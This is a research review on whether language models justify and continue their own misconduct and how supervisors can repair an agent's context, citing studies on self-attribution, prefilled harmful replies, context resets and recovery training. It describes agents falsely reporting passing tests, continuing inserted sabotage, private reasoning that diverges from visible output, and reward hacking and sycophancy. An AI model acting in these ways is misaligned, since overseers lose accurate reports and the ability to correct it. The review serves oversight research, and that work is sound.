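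More fundamentally, the study never compared GPT-4o's essay with the same kind of essay by someone else. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the study three times, and in some runs put the essay in the user's message instead of having the model write it. The ratings followed the essay's slant in every condition, whoever had written it. Self-justification is therefore not needed to explain most of the shift, since a model that has just read a page of praise for Putin will tend to praise him too. The result leaves open whether an essay the model wrote itself has a somewhat larger effect.

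Cummins and colleagues did not vary whether the model was given a choice, so their experiment does not explain why the shift was larger when GPT-4o was nominally free to choose. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues deny having claimed that GPT-4o is sentient and report new data that they say invalidate the criticism. They maintain that the model mimics human dissonance. Their original paper called the effect a "functional analog" of selfhood and left open how closely it follows the human mechanism.

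The effect of choice could also come from the wording. "You can choose, but this one would help us more" and "write this one" differ in more than the choice they offer, and small differences in wording often change a model's answers. A better experiment would vary both choice and authorship, for example by also showing GPT-4o an essay by another writer and saying either that the writer chose the side freely or that someone assigned it. If this description changed GPT-4o's answers in the same way, the effect would not depend on the model's own agency.

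In the later 39-laboratory study, people who were free to refuse to write an essay changed their opinions no more than people who were told to write one. GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice therefore matches the textbook account of people better than it matches the people in the largest test of that account. A model trained on decades of writing about cognitive dissonance might well produce this result.

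### Failing investments

In Staw's experiment, business students put more money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger gave the same case to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025). The model either made the first investment or inherited a predecessor's, then saw the results and divided $20 million.

| | Chosen division did badly | Chosen division did well |
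|---|---|---|
| The model made the first choice | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor made the first choice | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The figures are the average amounts given to the division chosen first. The model invested slightly less when it was responsible for a failure, the reverse of what Staw found, and mostly gave the money to whichever division was doing better. But the version with responsibility also warned the model that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. This warning, rather than having made the choice, could explain the extra caution.

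Barkett and colleagues did find escalation in two other set-ups. When two copies of the model deliberated as equals, 99.2% of the discussions ended in escalation, compared with 46.2% when one copy was the other's assistant. In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years. The executive had stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget.

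Neither result is evidence of self-justification. The deliberation study varied the two agents' rank but not who had made the first investment. The executive's commitment came from a script the model had just read, and the stock options gave the character a financial reason to support the division. A fair comparison would keep the divorce, the tuition and the options, and change only who had championed the division.

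Another model did not show the related sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a project because they have already spent money on it. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on projects with poor prospects. Mentioning past spending changed the share of decisions to continue by less than two percentage points in all twelve conditions, compared with about 35 points in people. However, Bose told the model outright that abandoning the project would cost less, which made the right answer easy to find, and did not vary who had spent the money.

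### Disowning a harmful reply

A model could also excuse an act by saying it never meant to do it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) wrote the openings of harmful replies, called prefills, for ten open models and let the models finish them. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Among the replies where the prefill had changed how the model handled the request, the models said they had meant 25.3% on average.

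The researchers measured recognition as

P(claims the reply | no prefill) − P(claims the reply | prefill)

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74 percentage points, but still claimed 12.7% of the prefilled replies as its own. Models with 3 or 4 billion weights either had small gaps or claimed the prefilled replies more often than their natural ones.

This gap does not isolate the effect of authorship, because in the cases counted here the model's own reply was usually a refusal and the inserted one was usually harmful. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted harmless text of the same length instead, the gap for the Qwen models fell to within one point of zero. These models claimed the inserted text about as often as their own, so their earlier answers seem to have depended on whether the text was harmful, not on who wrote it. For the two larger Gemma models, the gap was at least as large with harmless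 text, so their answers may depend more on where the text came from.

The wording of the question mattered too. The three larger Qwen models almost always said no when asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, with or without a prefill. So Qwen3-14B would usually deny both that it had meant a harmful reply and that anyone had interfered with the reply. Excuses also differed by model family. About half of the denials from Llama models cited a policy or ethical guideline, about half from Qwen models simply denied the intention, and about half from Gemma models blamed a failure of their safety protocols.

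Further experiments linked these denials to the models' refusal mechanism. The researchers edited the weights of six models to remove the internal refusal direction. The gap fell to within six points of zero in all six, and four of them claimed more of the prefilled replies as their own. Removing a random direction also closed part of the gap in several models, so the refusal direction is not the only factor. Training the models to answer the question about intention correctly widened the gap in all the models with at least 8 billion parameters. But the effect did not carry over to the question about tampering, and the training made most of the models more likely to complete a harmful opening.

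The denial of intent here looks more like a late refusal than like the self-protection that often leads people to deny intent. If denial and refusal share a mechanism, a conversation that has weakened a model's refusals may also have made it less ready to disown what it did. This remains a conjecture because Nguyen and colleagues tested only single prefilled replies.

### The human predictions, row by row

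The table below returns to the predictions that the psychological theories made about people and compares them with what experiments on models have found.

| Theory | Someone else performed the act | There was no choice | The first act was larger | A different person makes the next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Mixed: matched for code and visible answers, contradicted for essays | Matched by GPT-4o's essays | Untested | Untested |
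| Cognitive dissonance | Mixed, on the same evidence | Matched by GPT-4o's essays, unlike people in the 39 laboratories | Weak match: faulty code gained more than working code | Untested |
| Commitment and consistency | Mixed, on the same evidence | Matched by GPT-4o's essays | Untested | Untested |
| Growing used to dishonesty | Probably contradicted: some models continue inserted misconduct | No clear prediction | Weak match: small steps help some jailbreaks | Untested |
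| Moral cleansing | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Self-perception theory predicts that people learn nothing about themselves from other people's acts. Gemma's visible answers fit this prediction, since they lost their influence when the researchers attributed them to another model. The essays do not fit, because GPT-4o's opinion also shifted when an essay appeared in the user's message. The results of *Pigeonholing* were also mixed. The theory's prediction about choice matches the results of *Kernels of Selfhood*, although those come from only one model and two wordings.

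Dissonance theory and self-perception theory make the same predictions about authorship and choice, so these results cannot favour one over the other. Dissonance theory also predicts that people justify an act more when it clashes more with their standards. Ratings rose more for faulty patches, which fits this prediction, but ratings for working patches were already high and had less room to rise.

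According to commitment theory, effort and an audience also make people feel bound by their acts. None of these experiments varied effort or audience while keeping the act the same. In the investment results, o4-mini put slightly less money into its own failed choice than into a predecessor's, which counts against the theory's broader claim that people stand by a course they have chosen.

Some models continued sabotage that researchers had written into the record, which suggests that a model can continue misconduct without having committed any itself. This is evidence against the theory that models grow used to dishonesty as people may, because reading about someone else's misconduct should then have little effect. Gradually escalating requests succeeded against Llama-3, which fits the theory's emphasis on small steps, but the user's framing could also explain that result.

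If models show moral cleansing, they should behave better after a worse act. Several models in *History Anchors* reported the harm and stopped, but the harmful acts were not their own, and they might have behaved just as well after a record of harmless acts.

The last column has no evidence because the same user normally makes every request in these experiments. Researchers could easily announce a new user partway through. If a model stopped rating its own work leniently when the new user asked for the rating, its earlier leniency would look more like staying consistent with what it had told the first user than like a changed opinion of the work.

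### Similar behaviour, different causes

Even if a model's results matched the human ones in every respect, the cause would remain unclear. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) found each of 30 human biases in at least some of 20 models, so a human-looking result in one model is not surprising. Models' training data also includes descriptions of the experiments that psychologists use to reveal these biases.

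Bose showed that naming an experiment can greatly change a model's behaviour, using a famous conformity test in which other participants give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When the task was described as routine, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When the instructions named the experiment, it followed the group 83.3% of the time, and sometimes stated the right answer before overriding it. With invented symbols in place of lines, it followed the group 39.2% of the time. The model seems to have acted out the expected result or taken the experiment's name as an instruction. But naming the experiment did not produce a sunk-cost effect, and it barely changed the answers of two Llama models in the conformity test, so familiarity with a result does not always lead a model to reproduce it.

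This concern applies most to the essays on Putin and the failing investment, which closely follow classic experiments. Barkett and colleagues even kept the years 1967 and 1972 from the original case. The concern applies less to the code ratings, which resemble no famous experiment. A simpler explanation for those ratings is that people usually stand by work they hand in, and a model that has learned from their writing may rate its own patch well because it is imitating them. This would produce the same scores as self-justification, even if the model had no discomfort to relieve.

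Repeating the pill experiment on a model to separate dissonance from self-perception would mostly test what the model knows about the original experiment. Researchers can instead change a model's internal activity, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the refusal direction. However, nobody has identified a comparable pattern for discomfort about a past act.

None of these experiments shows that a model which judges its own bad act leniently is more likely to commit another, and this is the larger gap in the evidence for entrenchment. Khullar and colleagues, Kumaran and colleagues, and both sides of the dispute over Putin measured ratings, approvals, confidence or changes of answer. Nguyen and colleagues recorded what models said about a harmful reply but not what they did afterwards. Barkett and colleagues and Bose measured decisions, but investing in a weak division is not misconduct.

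When an agent reviews its own work before publishing it, a lenient approval can directly cause harm. In other settings, a lenient rating may have no consequences. If leniency drives further misconduct, models with a stronger self-attribution bias should also be more likely to continue their own misconduct than the same misconduct credited to someone else. Testing this would require measuring both the bias and the tendency to continue in the same models, and studies so far have measured only the bias.

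## Intervening partway through an interaction

The person supervising a coding agent discovers at turn 6 of a 12-turn task that three tests failed, although the agent had reported that all 215 passed. Whatever the reason for the false report, the supervisor has to decide what the model will read before it writes again. The table lists the main options, roughly from the least disruptive to the most. All of them are safer if the supervisor first pauses the agent and saves a copy of the log.

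| Option | What it removes | What it costs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction | Nothing | Almost nothing | The agent accepts the instruction and repeats the false claim |
| Ask the model to check or retract | Nothing | One extra turn | The agent defends the claim, or gives up true claims as readily as false ones |
| Supply trusted evidence | Nothing | The work of obtaining the evidence | The agent corrects this claim and misreports something else |
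| Edit the bad turn | One false statement | A record that no longer matches events | The claim returns from a later turn or a file |
| Summarise neutrally | The original wording and detail | Details the agent may need | The summary repeats the claim as a fact |
| Cut the history | Everything after a chosen point, or nearly everything | Tool results and good work | The agent repeats steps or loses track of the task |
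| Restart | The whole conversation | All progress not saved elsewhere | The agent finds the claim in its notes, or misbehaves again from a clean start |
| Hand over to another model | The original model, but not the log if the new model reads it | Time for the new model to learn the task | The new model continues the misconduct or leaves the damage unreported |

### Measuring what a repair leaves behind

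A conversation can look repaired and still lead to more misconduct than a clean one would. The residual effect is the difference from the clean baseline that remains after an attempted repair. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured it for wrong answers to factual questions as

Δ = p(w | repaired conversation) − p(w | clean conversation)

where w is a particular wrong answer and p is the probability that the model assigns to it.

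Suppose a model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.10 in a clean conversation, 0.80 after a user has pressed for it, and 0.45 after an instruction to ignore the user. The instruction has undone half of the rise, leaving a residual effect of 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. Comparing 0.45 only with 0.80 might give the impression that the repair had worked. Comparing it with zero would overstate the residual effect, because the model sometimes gives the wrong answer even in a clean conversation.

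Shnaidman tested seven open models, with about 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on 500 questions each from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers harder academic questions. Over three messages, a scripted user suggested a wrong answer, said they were pretty sure of it, and then insisted it was definitely correct. The model's answers to these messages stayed in the context. Shnaidman then applied a repair and asked the question again.

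Testing seven models on two benchmarks gave 14 cases. A repair counted as restoring a case only if the average results were close to the clean ones on five measures. For example, the residual effect had to be within 0.025 of zero, and accuracy could fall by no more than one percentage point.

| Repair | What the model still read | Cases restored |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the earlier pressure | The whole history | 2 of 14 |
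| Retraction by the user | The whole history | 2 of 14 |
| Stronger instruction in the system prompt | The whole history | 2 of 14 |
| Request to verify the answer | The whole history | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | A two-message summary and the question | 11 of 14 |
| Reconstruction of the task | The question and a note excluding the user's claims | 12 of 14 |
| Removal of the history | Only the final request | 14 of 14 |

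In these cases, users pressured small models about facts, and none of the cases involved misconduct. Shnaidman also acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier answers. Applying this ranking to an agent that has lied or sabotaged its work is therefore an inference. It is reasonable because any text left in the context can keep influencing the model, but a large model with extensive safety training might respond much better to a simple instruction.

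### Adding to the history

An instruction is the easiest repair to apply, but its effect varied widely. Across the 14 cases, the average probability of the wrong answer was 0.101 in a clean conversation and 0.404 after the instruction. The residual effect ranged from −0.058 for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA to 0.734 for Gemma-2-2B on MMLU-Pro. A supervisor therefore has to test an instruction on the model in question before relying on it.

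The only direct comparison between repeating a reminder and giving it once is very small. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, used nine invented users in 12-turn conversations to test whether a model would come to endorse unsupported beliefs. Each user had one conversation with periodic grounding (repeated interventions to bring the conversation back to what is supported), one with a single safety-minded description of the assistant's role, and one with neither.

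Periodic grounding scored 0.55 points lower than no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73) on a scale from −1 to 4, where higher scores meant more endorsement. There was no detectable difference between periodic grounding and the single description, whose scores were 0.03 points apart. Other models scored the replies, and the style of the replies gave some clue to which policy had produced them. The pilot compared policies applied to whole conversations, so it doesn't show whether reminders that begin at turn 7 can repair what happened at turn 6.

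In Shnaidman's experiment, asking the model to check its work did little better than an instruction, but the test was hard because the models had to verify the answer silently and reply with a single letter. Models do much better when the harm is obvious. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, placed the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer under the assistant's label. Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time when left to continue, but it caught between 95% and 99% of cases when asked whether its previous response was harmful. The method worked poorly on models that reason at length, and it raised false alarms on some harmless requests.

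A false test report is harder for a model to recognise than instructions for making a weapon, because the sentence "All 215 tests pass" is not harmful in itself. The model has to compare it with the test output. Even then, it may accept a false report, because models tend to rate their own work leniently, or retract a true one, because they tend to give up correct answers when someone objects.

Adding trusted evidence without changing the history worked far better than adding an instruction. It raised average accuracy from 0.368 to 0.929 and cut the share of answers that followed the user's wrong suggestion from 41.2% to 4.3%. However, Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmarks' reference answers, so the result shows what nearly perfect evidence can do. The supervisor of the coding agent can get evidence almost that good by rerunning the tests and pasting in the output. There is no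 such simple check for an agent that has manipulated a customer. Evidence also corrects only the claim it covers, so an agent that now reports the right number of failures may still hide a deleted test.

### Changing or removing the history

Editing the bad turn works only if the supervisor finds every place the damage has spread. Shnaidman took five cases with large residual effects and removed the three pressuring messages one at a time, starting with the most insistent. The average residual effect was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the most insistent message, and 0.278 without the two most insistent. It fell to 0.001 only when all three were gone. The mildest suggestion alone therefore preserved about 60% of the effect.

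Rewording the claim may not help either. When Shnaidman gave the answer options new letters, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose the wrong answer under its new letter 55% to 60% of the time, and chose the old letter no more often than chance. The supervisor should so look for the content of the false report in every later turn, including summaries and plans that depend on it. Replacing a single reply has sometimes saved an ordinary task from failing, but with the newest Claude models it can also remove later reasoning.

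A summary can preserve an earlier error. Shnaidman's neutral summary restored 11 cases, but it was a fixed text that did not name the wrong answer. It mentioned only that some answer options had come up and that no user claim counted as verified. A useful summary of a coding task has to include much more. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports that having a model summarise the history faithfully, even with more computing power, helped less than rebuilding the task from the user's messages.

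Their method uses a separate model, the analyser, which first reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants. The analyser then compares the assistant's work with that description, and the software can replace the conversation with the description and whatever work the analyser judged sound. On a set of difficult coding tasks that a user had revealed in pieces, this raised the success rate from 15.8% to 64.4%.

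When the analyser could see the assistant's replies during the first step, accuracy was lower than with no intervention on two of three kinds of task. Telling it to ignore the replies did not eliminate this loss. The researchers call this kind of pollution "contagious". Anyone rebuilding the coding task should therefore start from the user's request and the raw test output, and read the agent's own account only afterwards.

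Removing the history restored all 14 of Shnaidman's cases, but one version of this repair was bound to succeed because it left exactly the clean prompt. The other version kept a sentence telling the model to ignore any earlier preference. Removing history can also remove useful work. In the simulated telecoms support tasks in *Agentic Context Management*, deleting every assistant turn reduced the success rate to 0% for every model tested, because the results of tool calls existed only in those turns. A more careful reset in the same paper scored 7 to 12 percentage points lower than leaving the history alone, though there were too few runs to rule out chance.

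Cutting earlier context does less harm in ordinary chats. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of users' later messages needed no earlier context, and that replacing each assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often matched or beat keeping it in full. Deleting everything lowered quality substantially. For the coding agent, the best choice may be to go back to just before the false report, which keeps the edits and the test output but removes the claim and everything built on it. If the agent then makes the same false claim again, the removed text is not needed to explain the problem.

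Restarting the conversation clears the model's context but does not undo what the agent has already done. The agent may have changed the tests, emailed the team or written "all tests pass" in a notes file that it reads at the start of every session. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, study how an agent should return a computer from a harmful state to a safe one. In their main example, an agent installs what looks like a routine update, which secretly makes the machine take part in attacks on other computers. Starting a new conversation would leave the malicious program running.

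In 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans, people generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted repairs to more thorough ones. However, two people who rated the same pair of plans agreed only slightly more often than chance. This disagreement is a reason for an agent to ask the computer's owner before any drastic clean-up. A scoring model trained on these preferences helped agents choose better plans, with an advantage equivalent to winning about two in three comparisons against the unaided agent. The criteria for a good plan include avoiding new harm, telling people what happened and respecting the user's choices.

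Handing the task to another model helps only if the new model treats the log critically. Kirk and colleagues tested something close to a handover by giving four Claude models records of sabotage written by a different model. Opus 4.7 was the only one that never actively continued the sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a record that included reasoning about it, its private reasoning did not match its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A supervisor who reads only the new model's messages could therefore miss the sabotage. All four models could also tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they might behave worse in practice.

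### Leaving a corrected error in view

A model can also detect an error and restart its answer without help. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied this by steering models, which means altering their internal activity as they write. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question.

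Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in only 3.8% of steered replies, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose to 14.8% with an added instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

McKenzie and colleagues also gave the model the opening of an off-topic reply and let it continue without steering. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of these cases, and about 95% of those corrections improved the answer. With steering still active, only about half of its corrections did. Correcting an agent mid-task may likewise work better once the supervisor has removed the pressure towards misconduct, such as an impossible deadline. This is only an analogy, because drifting off topic is very different from lying.

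These results bear on whether an error should stay in the context after the agent has admitted and corrected it. One reason to remove it is that even a rejected claim has a residual effect. Shnaidman compared this effect across several earlier messages that mentioned the wrong answer.

| Earlier message | Average residual effect |
|---|---|
| No mention of the wrong answer | −0.002 |
| A previous user's claim, with a note not to treat it as evidence | 0.046 |
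| The wrong answer, described as unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A remark that some people mention the wrong answer | 0.165 |
| Three messages of direct pressure | 0.303 |

Labelling the claim as false removed most but not all of the effect. The comparison is uneven because the pressure took three messages and the other mentions took one. In the milder conditions, the models also had not given the wrong answer themselves, so the experiment did not test a model that admits its own error.

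The steering experiments give a reason to keep the correction. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of Llama's writing under continued steering. The average was 8.7 out of 100 with no helpful text before it, 30.4 after an ordinary passage on the right topic, and 54.5 after the model's own corrective text. The corrective text therefore raised the average about twice as much as an on-topic passage of similar length. The comparison probably favours the corrective text, because the researchers took it from episodes in which the model had already recovered. Still, the result fits the character account, under which an open correction is strong evidence that the assistant is honest.

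A sensible compromise is to keep the correction and leave out the original false sentence. The coding agent's context could include a note that an earlier report was wrong and that three tests fail, followed by the test output. Nobody has tested this on an agent's own misconduct. The user should see the full admission in any case, and the text shown to the user can differ from the text the model reads.

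### Training models to recover

Developers can also train a model to recover, so that less depends on a supervisor noticing in time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues trained models on "safety recovery examples", which begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* later tested a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received this kind of training. It refused far more often than the original model, but still only 47% to 61% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, depending on the set of requests.

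Their own method needs no retraining. Partway through a reply, software inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant turn, lets the model write up to 20 tokens, and stops the reply if those tokens contain a refusal. This restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to more than 95% with openings of up to 500 tokens. Without it, the rate was below 25% with openings of only 100 tokens.

Safety training has its strongest effect at the start of a turn, so an easy first step for a supervisor is to interrupt the agent and make it begin a new one. This may not be enough to stop an agent's misconduct, because the models that continued the sabotage shown in inserted records were also starting a new turn.

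Newer training methods use the model's own failures. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to mark the point where the trained model's written reasoning becomes unsafe. The method cuts the reasoning there, has the trained model continue from that point, and rewards it if the final answer is safe. The table shows what share of one set of adversarial requests each model handled safely.

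| Model | Before training | Trained without unsafe openings | Trained on openings prepared in advance | Trained on its own unsafe reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.6% | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.0% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.9% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 77.2% |

The advantage of using the model's own failures supports the concern that inserted text is an imperfect substitute for text a model wrote itself. Recovery remained difficult when the reasoning drifted gradually towards harm. On a test of such cases, the two DeepSeek models recovered 23.5% and 37% of the time, up from almost never before training. The experiments also covered only reasoning within a single reply, not agents that had acted badly several turns earlier.

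Some methods train a model to discard a bad reply and begin again, while others keep more of the reply. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes an earlier technique, BSAFE, in which the model flags the type of violation, rewrites only the harmful part and then continues. As with the supervisor's choice between restarting and editing, a partial rewrite saves good work but may leave some of the harm behind.

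Training can also teach a model to imitate recovery. When McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction, the model restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer.

Success on a narrow test may not carry over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training Claude models on scenarios resembling a test of misconduct lowered misconduct on that test but did not improve results on separate audits. Training a model to advise users on ethical dilemmas lowered misconduct on the test by as much with far less data, and also improved the audit results. A developer who trains an agent to admit that it falsely reported test results should therefore check whether it also admits other kinds of misconduct.

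### Training for consistency

Some developers use consistency training, which trains a model to give matching outputs to related inputs, such as the same question with and without the user's opinion. The method appeals to them because it needs few or no correct answers written by people. It changes the model's weights, so any harm lasts beyond the conversation.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 test models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, five of which train a model on its own answers. Together, these five methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. But they reduced sycophancy, here a tendency to confirm users' wrong answers, in only 25% of runs, and usually made it worse. A method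 that instead matches the model's internal activity lowered reward hacking by an average of 55.2 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 18.8.

Africa and Mani suggest that the effect of consistency training depends on how stable the bad behaviour is. Sycophantic replies followed much the same template, so consistency training strengthened them. Reward hacking took many forms, so the same training tended to weaken it. In two sizes of Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base models and by close to zero in the versions trained as assistants. The danger is therefore greatest when developers apply consistency training before other safety training.

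Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should do more to optimise models for consistency. They regard sycophancy as a kind of inconsistency, because the model's answer changes with the user's opinion, and they acknowledge Africa and Mani's result. Their argument is compatible with that result if the model already answers well when the user expresses no opinion, because consistency training then teaches it to give the same good answer whatever the user's opinion. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often lacked a good answer to begin with. Developers should therefore correct or remove misconduct in an agent's outputs before training on them.

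### Rules for the person who steps in

The coding agent's supervisor can first give the report and the raw test output to a model in a new conversation, without saying who wrote the report, and ask whether the two match. The supervisor can then inspect the code, the agent's notes and any messages it has sent. If the false report is recent, the supervisor can go back to the point before it, keep the test output and add a short note that three tests fail. If several turns depend on the report, rebuilding the task from the user's request and verified results is safer. Switching to another model makes most sense if a fresh copy of the original misbehaves again.

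| Rule | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Judge the act in a fresh context | Moderate. Models rate their own code more leniently in the original conversation, and an analyser that reads the assistant's replies can absorb their errors. |
| Rebuild or remove the history when an instruction fails | Strong for factual errors in small models, but untested for an agent's own misconduct. |
| Avoid blanket orders to stay consistent | Fairly strong, from *History Anchors*, though only for short scenarios with inserted histories. |
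| Keep the original log for investigators | No experiment has tested this. Without the log, nobody can establish what the agent did or rerun the task from an earlier point. |
| Check files and memory that survive a restart | Little direct evidence, but agents routinely read files written in earlier sessions. |
| Compare the repaired agent with a clean baseline | Strong as a matter of method, since no other comparison reveals the residual effect. |

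The last rule requires more than one successful attempt. If a repaired agent still gives a false report 5% of the time, it has a 36% chance of passing 20 independent trials without one. It takes 59 trials to bring that chance below 5%. The supervisor can run them on a copy of the project, where the agent can do no further damage, and run the same number from a clean start. If false reports are about equally common in both sets, there is no sign that the history is still having an effect, and editing it further is unlikely to help. The supervisor should then change the task, the instructions or the model.
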